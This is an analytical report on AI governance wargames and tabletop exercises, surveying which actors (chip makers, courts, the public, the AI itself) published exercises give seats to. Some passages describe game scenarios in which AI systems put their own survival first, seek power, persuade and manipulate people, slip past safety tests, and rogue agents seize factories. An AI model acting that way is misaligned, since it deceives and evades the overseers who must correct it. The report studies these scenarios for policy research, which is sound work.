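# Which actors AI governance wargames and tabletop exercises tend to leave out

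## What is an AI governance exercise, and what does it mean to leave an actor out?

In an AI governance exercise, people rehearse decisions about artificial intelligence. The players, often officials, researchers or company staff, act as governments, firms and other bodies and work through an imagined development, such as a cyberattack by AI agents or a race between two countries to build the more capable model. Ministries, think tanks and universities run these exercises because most of the events they cover have not happened yet, so there is little history to study. Afterwards the organisers write up what the players did, and many recommend policies based on it.

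AI governance exercises descend from military wargaming, which *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) traces to Prussia in the late eighteenth century. The early games had two armies, so it was easy to decide who should take part. That is much harder with AI, because governments, AI companies, chip makers, cloud providers, courts and voters can all affect how a crisis goes, and an afternoon's exercise has room for only a few of them. The paper treats the question of which organisations will matter for the future of AI as an open research problem.

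### From briefing to debrief

In an invented exercise called Long Pause, a government department wants to know whether it could stop companies from training very large AI models in an emergency. It invites nine people for an afternoon and splits them into three teams: the US president and advisers, the Chinese leadership, and the management of an American AI company. Each of these three is a role, meaning an actor that somebody plays, and the nine people are the participants. Each role also has a seat, because the people playing it can make their own decisions.

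The facilitator, who runs the exercise, opens with a briefing set in 2030. During a test, the company's newest model has broken into a power utility's control network, and nobody is sure that the company has contained it. Each team receives a page on its goals and resources. The teams then talk to one another and write down what they will do. The president's team orders a six-month halt to all large training runs and tells chip makers to stop supplying anyone who continues them.

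Somebody now has to rule on what follows, which wargamers call adjudication. The ruling settles whether an action succeeds and how actors without a seat respond. In Long Pause the facilitator rules that the chip makers obey and that deliveries stop within a week. The next turn starts with an inject, an event the organisers introduce, in this case a news report that a Chinese laboratory is preparing an equally large training run. The Chinese team, short of chips, agrees to talks. At the debrief the players explain their choices, and a few weeks later the department publishes an after-action report. Its main recommendation is that the government plan to enforce any future halt through the chip supply.

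Real exercises work similarly. In the role-plays that Avin and colleagues developed over more than 30 events, with between 3 and 70 participants each, a game usually had four to eight turns, each representing one or two years. Players negotiated, took private and then public actions, and heard from the facilitator how the world had changed. The facilitator decided the outcomes, sometimes with the help of a random number generator. At the debrief, the facilitator revealed any secrets, and players could record their disagreement with how actions had turned out. Avin and colleagues call this step crucial because the results of their freer games depended heavily on the facilitator's own picture of the world. But players can correct that picture only where they know more than the facilitator, and nobody at Long Pause has ever sold chips.

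Many of the decisions that shape an exercise are made before play begins. *The Analysis-Led Wargaming Framework* of the Defence Experimentation and Wargaming Hub, a British military centre that opened in 2024, starts with a contract between the organisers and whoever commissioned the exercise, which fixes the research question and the purpose. Designers then write the roles, so players who notice on the day that an actor is missing do so after all of this has been settled. Once play is over, the analysts separate first impressions from checked findings, show preliminary findings to the commissioner within two or three days, and deliver a report with caveats two to four weeks later.

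### Decision games, tabletop exercises and wargames

The smallest format is the decision game, in which one person or team gets a dilemma and limited time to choose, then explains the choice. Nobody plays the other side, and the scenario usually ends at the decision.

A tabletop exercise is a facilitated discussion, usually lasting a few hours, in which participants respond in role to a scenario. According to *Exercise Descriptions*, by the US emergency management agency FEMA, the aim is generally to improve understanding, find strengths and weaknesses, or change perceptions. The scenario stays constant in the basic form, while more elaborate versions add new developments, called injects, as the discussion proceeds. In the Day After AGI tabletop exercises run by RAND, a US research organisation, participants together play a committee of the president's senior security officials.

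In a wargame, people play opposing or interacting actors, and their decisions change what happens next. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook* lists three essentials: players who make decisions, friction that makes those decisions hard, and consequences the players must respond to. Friction can come from a live opponent, scripted injects, scarce resources, negotiation or poor information.

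Definitions of a wargame vary. NATO Allied Command Transformation counts even a led discussion with no formal rulings as a loose kind of wargame. The Defence Experimentation and Wargaming Hub places facilitated discussion at one end of a spectrum and reserves the word wargame, in its narrower sense, for the fully adversarial event at the other. For the question of missing actors, the label matters less than whether anyone plays the other actors and can respond for them. In a decision game, outside actors exist only in the briefing paper. In a tabletop with a single team, they reach the players through injects and the facilitator. One actor can refuse what another wants only when separate teams play them. Long Pause is a small wargame. If the department had invited only the president's team, whoever wrote the script would have decided whether China was cooperative or hostile, as with the chip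 makers.

### Four purposes, and the cast that each one needs

Which actors an exercise should include depends on what its organisers want to learn. Elizabeth Bartels, a game designer who has worked at RAND, distinguishes four purposes for games about national security policy: exploring a system, comparing conditions, finding new options and evaluating performance.

Organisers who run an exercise to explore a system want to better understand how the parts of a problem are connected, including who affects whom. This purpose needs the widest range of actors, because each missing actor leaves a gap in that understanding. If the department had run Long Pause only to learn what an emergency halt involves, a chip maker would have been among the first invited.

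To compare conditions, organisers run the same game several times and change one thing, such as whether the United States already restricts chip exports. The cast can be small, but it must stay the same in every run and include the actors through whom the change has its effect. A chip maker that loses its foreign sales behaves differently from one that keeps them, so if nobody plays the chip maker, the runs may show no difference for that reason alone.

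An exercise meant to find new options benefits from participants who know of tools the others don't. For example, an engineer from a chip company might suggest limiting the chips remotely, so that the president would not need to impose an embargo. Matching the real distribution of power matters less in this kind of exercise, because the organisers can check later whether an idea would work.

Evaluation varies the most of the four. If the department wants to judge its plan for a halt, it needs the people who would have to carry out the plan and those who would resist it. If it only wants to see whether the president's advisers can reach a decision in an hour, a few well-written injects may be enough.

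How firmly anyone can state a wargame's results depends partly on the questions it was designed to address. In *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame*, published by War on the Rocks, Bartels advises sponsors that broad, open questions tend to produce topics for further analysis, while more focused ones tend to produce specific hypotheses. NATO Allied Command Transformation is stricter, saying that a wargame alone does not predict or validate, and that its insights need testing by other methods. The recommendation from Long Pause goes well beyond these limits.

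### Five levels of presence

An actor without a seat may still appear in an exercise. The table shows one chip maker in five versions of Long Pause. "Compute" is the computing power used to train and run AI models.

| Level of presence | The chip maker in Long Pause | Who decides what it does |
|---|---|---|
| Has a seat | A participant plays the chief executive and can agree, refuse or bargain when the order comes | The participant |
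| Voiced by the facilitator | The president's team gives the order, and the facilitator announces that the firm obeys | The facilitator, on the spot |
| Appears as an inject | A news bulletin at the start of a turn reports that the firm has stopped deliveries | The organisers, before play |
| Reduced to a rule or dice roll | Every team has a compute score, and a halt order takes two points off it | The designers, by formula |
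| Absent | Teams train models and nobody mentions chips | Nobody |

The department's own version was the one in the second row. An experienced facilitator can do that job well, but must imagine the firm's interests while also keeping time and answering three teams. Some evidence suggests that imagining a role is a poor substitute for playing it. Avin and colleagues cite work by Green, Graefe and Armstrong, who found that both experts and novices forecast decisions in conflicts badly when asked to imagine themselves in the other person's position. When subjects took on the roles and dealt with one another, their group decisions came much closer to what the real parties had done. Avin and colleagues also cite older experiments in which people given identical data made different forecasts depending on their assigned role. Neither result concerns AI, but they suggest that giving an actor its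 own player adds someone who reads the situation from one side and pushes back, which a well-informed narrator has trouble doing.

An exercise can include an actor without letting anyone decide freely what that actor does. NATO Allied Command Transformation describes role-players who represent factions and pass information to the players, and opposing teams that the game's director partly or wholly controls. Someone who plays a chip maker under instructions to comply is closer to an inject, a scripted event introduced by the organizers, than to a player. In Predd, Chessen and Smith's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (2025), a simulated National Security Advisor facilitates the discussion, so one person both holds a role and steers the conversation.

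Unlike a facilitator, a formula treats every team alike, works the same way in every run, and is open to inspection by critics. But it cannot surprise anyone. Avin and colleagues built a "world chaos" score into a later version of their game, a single number for global instability that covered many of the harms AI might cause. In a design like that, public anger can push the number up, but the public cannot organise, bargain or change its mind. The five levels therefore rank how independently an actor can behave, not how good the design is. A rule may work well for an actor whose behaviour is simple and well understood.

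An actor's level can also change during play. Some players in the games of Avin and colleagues founded organisations that the designers had not provided for, and a team in Long Pause could likewise telephone the chip maker and force the facilitator to speak for it. Complete absence is the hardest level to detect afterwards because it leaves nothing in the record, whereas a bad ruling about chip makers can at least be disputed.

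### The role and the person who plays it

An exercise can also leave an actor out by including its role but giving it to people who do not know the actor. Suppose that the department repeats Long Pause with a fourth seat for the chip maker and gives it to a defence analyst. When the order arrives, the analyst thinks of national security and complies at once, without considering that the firm sold this year's output months ago or that a contractor in another country makes the chips. The after-action report can now state that the chip maker agreed to the halt. In one respect the department is worse off than before, because a guess that the facilitator used to make now looks like testimony from the chip maker.

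Participants normally differ somewhat from the people they play. Heads of state and chief executives rarely have time to attend, and those who do attend were chosen for their general knowledge. In the ten exercises in Shenk, Chessen and colleagues' *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (2026), the 119 participants were senior officials, analysts and subject-matter experts. Players also understand some roles better than others. Avin and colleagues noticed that many players had at least some idea of what a US president cares about and can do, but that this was not true for technology chief executives or heads of AI laboratories. They wrote information sheets for each organisation and character to help players understand them.

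People disagree about how much knowledge a player needs. NATO Allied Command Transformation wants players qualified for the roles they fill, and sees little scientific support for the idea that uninformed participants bring valuable insights. Forecasting research gives some support to the opposite view, since the subjects who did well were not the people they were playing. The two positions may be compatible, because some kinds of knowledge are easier to supply than others. A short brief can explain who wants what in a quarrel, and players can work out the rest by interacting. A brief is much less able to convey what a firm's contracts allow or how long a factory takes to adapt, and a player who lacks such facts will probably rely on common sense instead. So to tell who was represented, a reader needs both the list of roles and at least a rough idea of who played each one.

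### When an omission matters

Every exercise leaves out nearly everyone, so an actor's absence is not a flaw by itself. An omission matters when the actor could have blocked or enabled a decision that the findings depend on, or made that decision harder or easier.

Long Pause fails on all three counts. The chip maker could have blocked the halt without meaning to, if the AI companies already had all the chips they needed for six months. It could have enabled a milder policy by offering to limit its chips remotely. It could also have added to the order's drawbacks by demanding compensation for lost sales or warning that foreign customers would turn to a competitor. Any of these might have changed what the president's team did, and therefore the recommendation to rely on the chip supply.

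The same exercise could also have shown, for example, that the president's advisers could not agree on which department had the authority to order a halt. The chip maker's absence does not affect that finding. The criterion therefore applies to each finding separately, and a single after-action report can contain a valid observation alongside a recommendation that the missing actor undermines.

"Could have" should apply only when the actor had the means and could have used them within the time the scenario covers. A company that needs four years to build a factory, for example, cannot relieve a six-month shortage. An actor can also matter without acting. If the president's team had expected the chip maker to fight the order, the team might never have given it. The fact that nobody in the room raised the issue is weak evidence that it was unimportant, especially when the people most likely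 to raise it were absent.

An organiser can use the criterion to judge whether an exercise's lessons are sound, but not to decide who deserves a hearing. Avin and colleagues acknowledge that they concentrated on powerful actors at the expense of marginalised ones, and they cite research in which role-play built empathy for people in weaker positions. Workers who would lose their jobs in a six-month halt may have no way to stop it or make it harder to impose. If the department wants its officials to understand how such an order would affect those workers, it still has reason to include them in the exercise.

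## Who has a seat in the published exercises?

Governments hold most of the seats in published AI exercises, usually through a president, security ministers or their advisers. Large AI companies come next. China has its own players in some exercises but appears only in the briefing in others. Organisers very rarely give a seat to chip makers, courts or parliaments, though a few have included the public, Europe and the AI system as players.

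Nobody appears to have published a count of this kind, so the two tables below are this report's own reading of a sample of eleven exercises. The entries come from organisers' role lists where these exist, and otherwise from accounts of who took part by organisers, players and journalists. The exercises differ a good deal in design, and how a session runs affects what an actor without a seat can still do in it.

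### Intelligence Rising: two states and two companies

Intelligence Rising grew out of role-plays that Avin and colleagues developed. The first were free-form games in which players chose their own roles and could attempt anything. Across these games, the roles included presidents, generals, health departments, diplomats, robotics firms, weapons makers, universities, advocacy groups, the European Union and the United Nations. Players were advised that about one action in ten should be something they thought had only a 10 per cent chance of happening.

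Even so, the facilitator had to supply much of the detail. In one game in Cambridge, three players were the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. By 2035, unemployment in the game had reached 17.1 per cent, yet people were mostly content because of social services such as a universal basic income. The facilitator determined the effects of the players' actions, so one person decided that people, including the unemployed, were mostly content.

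The designers then fixed the cast, partly to study particular questions, such as how relations between the United States and China affect which technologies get built. The new version had eight players:

- the president and the minister of national defence of China
- the president and the secretary of defence of the United States
- the chief executive and the head of the AI laboratory at Tencent, a Chinese technology company
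- the chief executive and the head of the AI laboratory at Alphabet, the parent company of Google

In this version, players start each turn by negotiating. Each organisation then divides a limited supply of AI "talent" between research, which unlocks new technologies on a branching chart, and development, which turns the technologies it already has into products. It can do this work openly or in secret. Players roll one die for each unit of talent on a project to see whether it succeeds, and a finished product changes some of the game's scores. They can also take other public and private actions, including moving talent between organisations.

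AI in this design is a set of technologies for players to unlock, with no aims of its own. AI researchers are a resource that the organisations compete for. They cannot resign, leak a document or refuse to work on a weapon, as real researchers can, unless the facilitator improvises it.

Intelligence Rising has kept the same basic team structure. Its developers have reviewed 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024 with teams for two states and two technology companies, and Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) also gives four teams as the usual number. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Intelligence Rising* lists five editions for different audiences, including an online role-play and an educational board game.

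The developers concluded from their games that technology firms generally end up racing each other, and that firms stress safety to governments while often giving it low priority internally. Axios also reports that governments that believe they are falling behind sometimes use military action to stop the leader from deploying a very powerful system. The finding about safety is more informative than the one about racing, because it concerns how firm and government players treated one another, and no rule told the firms to say one thing and do another. The racing is less of a discovery because Avin and colleagues included scarce talent in the game to explore competition, and a cast of two rival states and two rival firms gives players few others to deal with.

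### RAND's Day After AGI exercises: one committee

Everyone in RAND's series of exercises on artificial general intelligence (AGI) plays on the same side. Ten to 16 participants usually make up the Principals Committee, the president's committee of security officials, and the facilitator chairs it. AGI often means AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person, although Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) point out in *Infinite Potential* that people still dispute the definition.

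A session lasts two hours and has two turns. In the first, a subject-matter expert briefs the committee on a crisis and answers questions. The players discuss what the government's goals should be, review options prepared by their fictional staffs, and make a recommendation to the president. In the second turn, the crisis changes, usually for the worse, and the committee meets again. At the end, the facilitator asks the players what they think of their first response. Some groups also consider what could have prevented the crisis. The scenarios are set 12 to 18 months in the future, and players are to assume that politics and alliances look much as they do today unless they are briefed otherwise.

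The Robot Insurgency scenario begins with a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and utilities that has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the scenario, the committee learns that AI agents under no one's control carried out the attack. The agents have spread through networks worldwide and started to take over factories. RAND ran the scenario four times from spring 2025, with 50 participants in total, and made small changes between runs.

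No one plays China in this scenario, but China was central to the committee's discussions. Players thought that if China was behind the attack, the United States should prepare for Chinese moves elsewhere, for instance around Taiwan. If a rogue AI was behind it, they wanted rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks. They saw these responses as incompatible, so they asked for better ways to find out who was responsible. The committee would want to know this whether or not someone played China. However, the four runs of the exercise offer no evidence on whether China would agree to lock down its networks within days.

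Two Moonshots, which RAND ran six times, has the same gap. Predd and colleagues describe an opening in which US intelligence reports that the Chinese leadership will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American AI company claims that it has reached AGI and asks the government for direct support. Players who worried most about AI safety were drawn to an understanding with China, though no one was there to accept or reject it on China's behalf. Those who worried most about falling behind wanted to counter China's progress or speed up America's.

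The company in Two Moonshots is also an inject, so it can act opportunistically only in ways written into the scenario. Players recognised that they had to judge whether its technical claims were true, but they could not make support conditional on an inspection and see how the chief executive responded. A simulation at Georgia Tech suggests what a player might have added. One participant represented OpenAI and, as tension over Taiwan grew, pushed hard for lucrative military contracts under the slogan "A free Taiwan is a fee Taiwan". The closing discussion turned to how the profit motive might distort information and speed up an arms race.

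RAND's largest published set of runs is the Viral Uplift series by Shenk and colleagues. In its scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic while several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. ThinkTankWeekly's *Infinite Potential* (2026), a short summary of their report, describes the players as responding in place of the National Security Council.

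RAND's researchers use these exercises to record which judgements players struggle with and which capabilities and plans they wish they had, and a committee of officials is a sensible source for that. Smith and colleagues leave judgements about the best policies to later analysis of more runs. They chose the two-hour format, which requires no preparation, so that they could repeat a scenario with many groups.

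The Day After format can include participants and roles from outside government. A much earlier exercise of this kind, described in RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare*, included people from the telecommunications and information-systems industries alongside national security officials. In the AGI series, players in the Business and Civil Society scenario played business and civil society leaders, according to Society Speaks' *Infinite Potential* (2026).

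### The AI Futures Project exercise: a wider cast

The AI Futures Project produced *AI 2027*, a forecast in which AI systems help to build better AI systems and reach superhuman ability by the end of 2027. In its tabletop exercise, run by both project staff and local groups, separate players represent actors with conflicting aims. *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, from the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, lists roles for the US government, the leadership and the safety team of a leading AI company, China, the press and public, and the AIs themselves.

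The Montréal session starts in January 2028, when an American company has just built an AI that works like a remote employee and is as good as the company's best engineers at coding. Each turn takes about half an hour and stands for one to three months. Players do what they think their actor would do, given its knowledge and incentives. The facilitator, whose title is "Reality", plays the rest of the world, rules on contested actions and rolls dice when the outcome is uncertain. The session takes three to four hours.

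*ai-2027 Tabletop Exercise*, the invitation to a game in Munich, quotes an opening set in April 2027, after China has stolen the leading American model and started running its own copy. A later Munich game offered the role of DeepSeek, a Chinese company known for publishing its models' weights. This comes close to a seat for an open-weight developer, although the invitation did not specify whether the player could publish a model during the game.

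The roles also change with the scenario. In a variant called Optimal China, the Chinese leadership is competent, very worried about AI, and unwilling to accept either a catastrophe or American dominance. Players represented Europe, the leading AI companies and the safety community, meaning the researchers and organisations that work to prevent AI disasters. The AIs won easily. In another variant, Plan A, a worried and competent US government led an agreement to pause AI development, and the humans won.

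One player concluded that China has much less leverage than the United States to bring about a pause, because the United States has more computing power and international influence. In the Plan A game, China could not persuade even economic partners such as Brazil to back its counterproposal, because they were afraid to oppose the United States. Brazil is not among the roles that organisers and players have described, so the facilitator probably decided how it would respond. The player's point about computing power rests on the game's starting conditions, but the point about influence may rest on the facilitator's decision. A player representing Brazil might have asked both sides for a better offer.

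### The AI system as a player

Organisers who give the AI a seat must decide what its goals are and who can play it. Steven Adler, an AI researcher, played the AI in a game with about a dozen people. Others played the US president and chief of staff, and one player represented the entire AI safety community. Adler first rolled dice to set the AI's values, because the organisers believe that nobody yet knows how to make such systems reliably adopt the goals their developers intend. The resulting AI was not malicious but would put its own survival ahead of doing right by humanity.

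The dice prevent the organisers from deciding in advance whether the AI is dangerous. They also make the outcome of a single game depend partly on luck, and two games with the same cast may differ because the AI had different goals. Anyone comparing how two governments handled the crisis would need to know the AI's goals in each game.

Playing a superhuman mind is the harder problem. Adler expected a real superintelligence to devise better plans than Adler could, so a game may understate what such a system could do. A game may also overstate it, because no player can be superhumanly persuasive and someone must grant that the persuasion works. In the Optimal China game, the AIs gained influence early by advising everyone who mattered and exploiting conflicts between people. One player wondered afterwards whether real systems would be that persuasive.

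Some of what happened in that game would have been difficult to script. The AI wanted power but kept to certain ethical limits, so the American companies' safety tests, which looked mainly for flagrant misconduct, missed the problem. When people inside one company fought for control, it mattered who physically held the computers and who wrote the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before it starts work. The AI player also had systems with different instructions conflict with each other.

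As that last detail suggests, the game simplified matters by having one person play a whole population of AIs. A single company's systems made up about 20 per cent of all AIs at the start and more than 50 per cent at one point. The five largest groups controlled roughly 90 per cent of the computing power, money and access to powerful people, and the general public's AIs barely affected the result. Some people who discussed the game afterwards expected a far more scattered world, with thousands or millions of AIs pursuing separate goals. A single seat for "the AI" would represent that world poorly.

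In most other exercises AI is a technology or an event. In Robot Insurgency, for example, the rogue agents have no known motives, and nobody can negotiate with them or trick them. Their behaviour is scripted, so the organisers can keep the threat identical in every run, which helps them compare how different committees react. But it also means that no countermeasure the committee recommends can fail because the agents adapt to it.

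### Exercises where companies represent themselves

Real companies took part in two American exercises. In June 2024 CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, announced that it had held a four-hour tabletop exercise on an AI security incident with more than 50 specialists from government and industry, who represented their own organisations. In an exercise of this kind, the organisers decide which actors to include by choosing whom to invite rather than which roles to assign.

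The US Army ran a similar exercise in May 2026. Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry* reports that executives from 14 technology companies joined Army officials and US Cyber Command for AI Table Top Exercise 2.0 (AI TTX 2.0). The scenario was set in 2027, during an Indo-Pacific crisis that had grown into a cyber war. An adversary was using AI to launch waves of attacks that adapted to the Army's defences, arguably faster than human defenders could respond.

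Each executive in turn suggested how to handle the conflict, and officers and officials then asked questions. The exercise did not simulate the fighting step by step, so nothing the executives proposed changed what happened next. For that reason, the companies hardly had seats, even though their executives took part. An executive could recommend an autonomous defence system, for example, without the adversary getting a turn to fool it.

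Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads Army Cyber Command, said the main lesson of the exercise was that the Army must work out how much risk to accept from AI agents. The Army is considering giving them more autonomy in wartime. Breaking Defense doesn't mention anyone playing those agents, or playing a defensive system that misread an attack and shut down the wrong network. The exercise could show that human defenders may be too slow, which was already its premise, but not that agents with more autonomy would do better. The Army also plans to buy some of the tools suggested in the exercise and test them with two cyber defence units. The tests should help answer that question, and they are especially useful because the suggestions came from an industry that sells such tools.

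### The sample in two tables

The first table shows who had a seat. "Reported" marks the date of publication where the date of play is not public.

| Exercise | Date | Organiser | Who has a seat | Runs and players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form role-plays | Reported 2020 | Avin and colleagues | Varies: governments, companies, non-governmental groups, EU, UN | Over 30 events, 3 to 70 players each |
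| Intelligence Rising | September 2020 to July 2024 | Researchers from Cambridge, Oxford and Wichita State | Two states, two technology companies | 43 games; players not stated |
| Two Moonshots | Reported October 2025 | RAND | US president's security advisers | 6 runs; players not stated |
| Robot Insurgency | From spring 2025 | RAND | US Principals Committee | 4 runs, 50 players |
| Viral Uplift | Reported April 2026 | RAND | US National Security Council | 10 runs, 119 players |
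| Business and Civil Society | Reported 2026 | RAND | Business and civil society leaders | Not stated |
| European cabinet exercises | Reported July 2026 | RAND Europe, UK AI Security Institute, Mila | A national cabinet | 3 runs, 15 to 20 players each |
| AI Futures Project exercise | Various | AI Futures Project and local groups | US government, AI company, China, press and public, AIs; others vary | Runs not stated; about 12 players in Adler's game |
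| AI TTX 2.0 | May 2026 | US Army | Army, Cyber Command and 14 companies, as themselves | 1 run; total players not stated |
| No Man's Land | Not stated | Lux Capital | American AI companies, politics, defence | 8 players a game; runs not stated |
| The Endgame | Not stated | D. Scott Phoenix | Include "The Public" and "Capital" | About 40 players; runs not stated |

The second table gives the level of presence for six actors. "No seat" means that the actor is not among the known roles, but public sources don't show whether the facilitator spoke for it or nobody mentioned it. "Not stated" means that the published roles are too incomplete to tell whether the actor had a seat.

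| Exercise | Open-weight developers | Compute suppliers | Courts and legislatures | The public | Mid-sized states | The AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form role-plays | Not stated | Possible seat (infrastructure firms) | Not stated | Advocacy groups in some games | EU in some games | Facilitator |
| Intelligence Rising | No seat | No seat | No seat | Partly a rule (instability score in an early version) | No seat | Rule |
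| Two Moonshots | No seat | No seat | No seat | No seat | No seat | Inject |
| Robot Insurgency | No seat | No seat | No seat | Inject, as victims | No seat | Inject |
| Viral Uplift | No seat | No seat | No seat | Inject, as victims | No seat | Inject |
| Business and Civil Society | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Seat, through civil society | Not stated | Not stated |
| European cabinet exercises | Inject | No seat | No seat | No seat | Seat | Inject |
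| AI Futures Project exercise | Possible seat (DeepSeek in one game) | Facilitator | Facilitator | Seat | Europe in some games | Seat |
| AI TTX 2.0 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Inject |
| No Man's Land | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Voters, level unclear | No seat | Not stated |
| The Endgame | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Seat | Not stated | Not stated |

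Courts and legislatures have no confirmed seat in any exercise in the sample. Compute suppliers may have a seat in some of the early free-form games, where the corporate roles included technology infrastructure firms. The public has a seat of some kind in three exercises, the most of the six actors, though that seat can be one person playing both the press and the entire population.

Organisers have repeated and documented the exercises with the narrowest casts the most. Intelligence Rising and the three RAND scenarios with a known number of runs total 63 sessions, and none of these designs has a seat for any of the six actors. The broader games have much less public documentation. One of the few public descriptions of The Endgame, a live-action game with about 40 players, is *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design*, by a game designer who attended an early preview. A policy adviser looking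 for findings to cite will therefore mostly come across the narrow exercises, even if a fair number of people have played in the broader ones.

Mid-sized states appear mainly when the exercise takes place in one. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France in which senior officials played a cabinet and an open-weight model arrived as an inject in the second turn. Canada also had an exercise in 2025. These sessions centre on the mid-sized state and may have no player for the great powers.

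Who organises an exercise also seems to affect who gets a seat. Lux Capital, an investment firm, built a game about how the American military buys technology. The firm's *No Man's Land* has seats for leaders of AI companies, politics and the defence sector, while voters in the background may remove the president. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* describes an exercise in which teams argued about the legal limits of national security action. The published description includes roles for the CIA, the State Department and China, but mentions none for a judge.

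Campaigners can also give themselves the central roles. *AGI Animals Wargame* reports on an exercise in Warsaw in September 2025 with 19 leaders of the animal movement. Moves by the great powers and shocks to the food supply repeatedly pushed animal welfare aside, and mass mobilisation struggled against political crackdowns. This is a useful warning for campaigners who rely on mass mobilisation, but it depends on how readily the governments in the exercise cracked down. A game run for a security ministry would probably not have tested such tactics.

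### What the sample leaves out

The published exercises are a small part of those that have been run. Girven, writing about RAND's platform when its first report came out, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours. At two hours a session, that is about 13 players a run, which fits the published format. Girven named Cyber Surprise among the scenarios still to be written up. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now reports hundreds of simulations, while the three scenarios with stated totals cover 20 runs. The other sessions may have had broader or narrower casts.

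Many other exercises leave no public record, or only a partial one. Governments can classify theirs, and companies have little reason to publish exercises that rehearse their own failures. Players sometimes take part under the Chatham House Rule, which allows them to repeat what people said but not who said it, so even a frank account may omit the roles. The sample includes no exercises by the Chinese government, but this does not mean that Chinese officials do not hold them.

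The sample also leans towards English-language sources and organisations that depend on publishing for their income. It is enough to show that some designs omit courts or chip makers and that others include the public or the AI, but not to estimate how common these choices are in AI exercises generally. Role lists also don't record what facilitators did on the day. A chip maker marked "no seat" may have had a well-informed facilitator arguing its case for half an hour, or may never have come up.

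## Why do designers leave actors out, and when does it distort the result?

Designers usually leave actors out for practical reasons. They have a few hours, a limited number of players, a sponsor with a particular question, and their own idea of who holds power. Intelligence Rising, the game with two states and two technology companies, is the best-documented case, because its developers began with an open cast of actors and later closed it.

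### From an open cast to four teams

In July 2017, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and Shahar Avin in Cambridge tried out a first role-play, according to *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025). The games stayed free-form for the next two years, with roles from presidents to advocacy groups and an equally wide range of subjects. Avin and colleagues list religion, new social movements, the environment, wealth redistribution and the hardware supply chain among the topics, and a single game often touched on five or more.

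Avin and colleagues found it difficult to identify patterns across the games because the scenarios differed so much. Suppose that a game with a UN official, a weapons maker and a university ends in a treaty, and a game with three presidents ends in war. Nobody could tell whether the difference came from the cast, the players, the scenario or the facilitator's rulings.

In September 2019, a five-day workshop in Oxford turned the role-play into a structured game with four fixed teams, each limited to two policy actions a turn. Because every game now had the same kinds of team, the facilitators could start to see which behaviours recurred. Gruetzemacher and colleagues later sorted the recurring behaviours from 43 games into twelve groups, including espionage, races between companies, alliances along national lines and conflict over Taiwan.

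Religion, social movements and the environment are not among the twelve recurring subjects. Some narrowing was inevitable, since the broader list includes anything that came up even once. But players also have little reason to raise such subjects in a game without a church, a union or a campaign group.

### Time, and the number of relations

The 43 games took almost 200 hours, or a little over four and a half hours each on average. Every added actor uses up some of that time, mostly through its dealings with the others. Four actors form 6 pairs and eight form 28, so doubling the cast gives the facilitator more than four times as many possible bargains and quarrels to follow. The number of possible alliances of two or more actors grows faster still, from 11 with four actors to 247 with eight.

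Talking time grows more slowly than the number of pairs, because several pairs can talk at once. If every pair talks for five minutes per turn, four teams need three rounds of talks, or 15 minutes, and eight teams need seven rounds, or 35 minutes. Over five turns, that adds up to 75 minutes for four teams and 175 minutes for eight. The facilitator's work can't be done in parallel like this. With two policy actions per team, eight teams submit 16 actions per turn, twice as many as four teams, and any action may affect any other team. One person who had played both The Endgame and an AI Futures game complained that both relied on quick, improvised rulings by a facilitator short of time.

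These numbers are a good argument against doubling the number of actors but a weaker one against adding a single actor. A judge added to a game with four teams would not have to bargain with all of them. If the judge dealt only with the American government and one American company, the number of relations would rise from 6 to 8.

The person playing the judge would also have nothing to do for most of the afternoon, which designers try to avoid. The Endgame originally had an EU team, but its players apparently found little to do, and the only states in a later version were the United States and China. A designer planning a successor to the game described TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, as vital but doubted that it would be interesting to play. Designers can therefore leave out an important actor because playing it would be boring. Organisers could avoid this by having one person play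 several actors that each act rarely.

### The sponsor's question and the available experts

The sponsor's question often determines which actors a game includes. No Man's Land, by Lux Capital, is about American defence technology, so all eight players have American roles. The Institute for Security and Technology wanted to know how national security officials would handle a possible loss of control at a leading AI laboratory, and most participants in its exercise took roles in the national security system.

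Avin and colleagues, who designed Intelligence Rising, chose seven questions for the structured game to explore. Five mention states or corporations, and none mentions anyone else. One is how far states are willing to pay for the harm their corporate champions cause. Players can explore this with only a government and a company, but then nobody represents the people harmed, whose demands are one of the main reasons a government might pay.

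Organisers also need people who can play the roles. For some of the free-form games, the facilitator met each player beforehand for 15 to 30 minutes to work out the role, or two to four hours in total for eight players. Players who already know the actor save much of that effort, so organisers may be tempted to choose roles that suit the people they have invited.

AI governance exercises tend to recruit similar kinds of players. Adler's *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* describes players drawing on their experience in areas such as AI and national security. Organisers of at least one Intelligence Rising game told players they had been chosen for their background in developing or regulating AI. Such people can play a laboratory head or a security adviser fairly well, but they are less likely to know what a trade union or an appeal court would do, or to notice that these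 actors are missing.

### The designers' picture of power, and its age

Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that a few companies and the states that directly govern them have far more power over AI than anyone else, because talent, money and computing power are concentrated in the leading firms. They designed the game so that companies race ahead and create problems for states unless governments act early. In most games, the government teams did not act early enough, which is a finding about the players, but the penalty for delay was part of the design.

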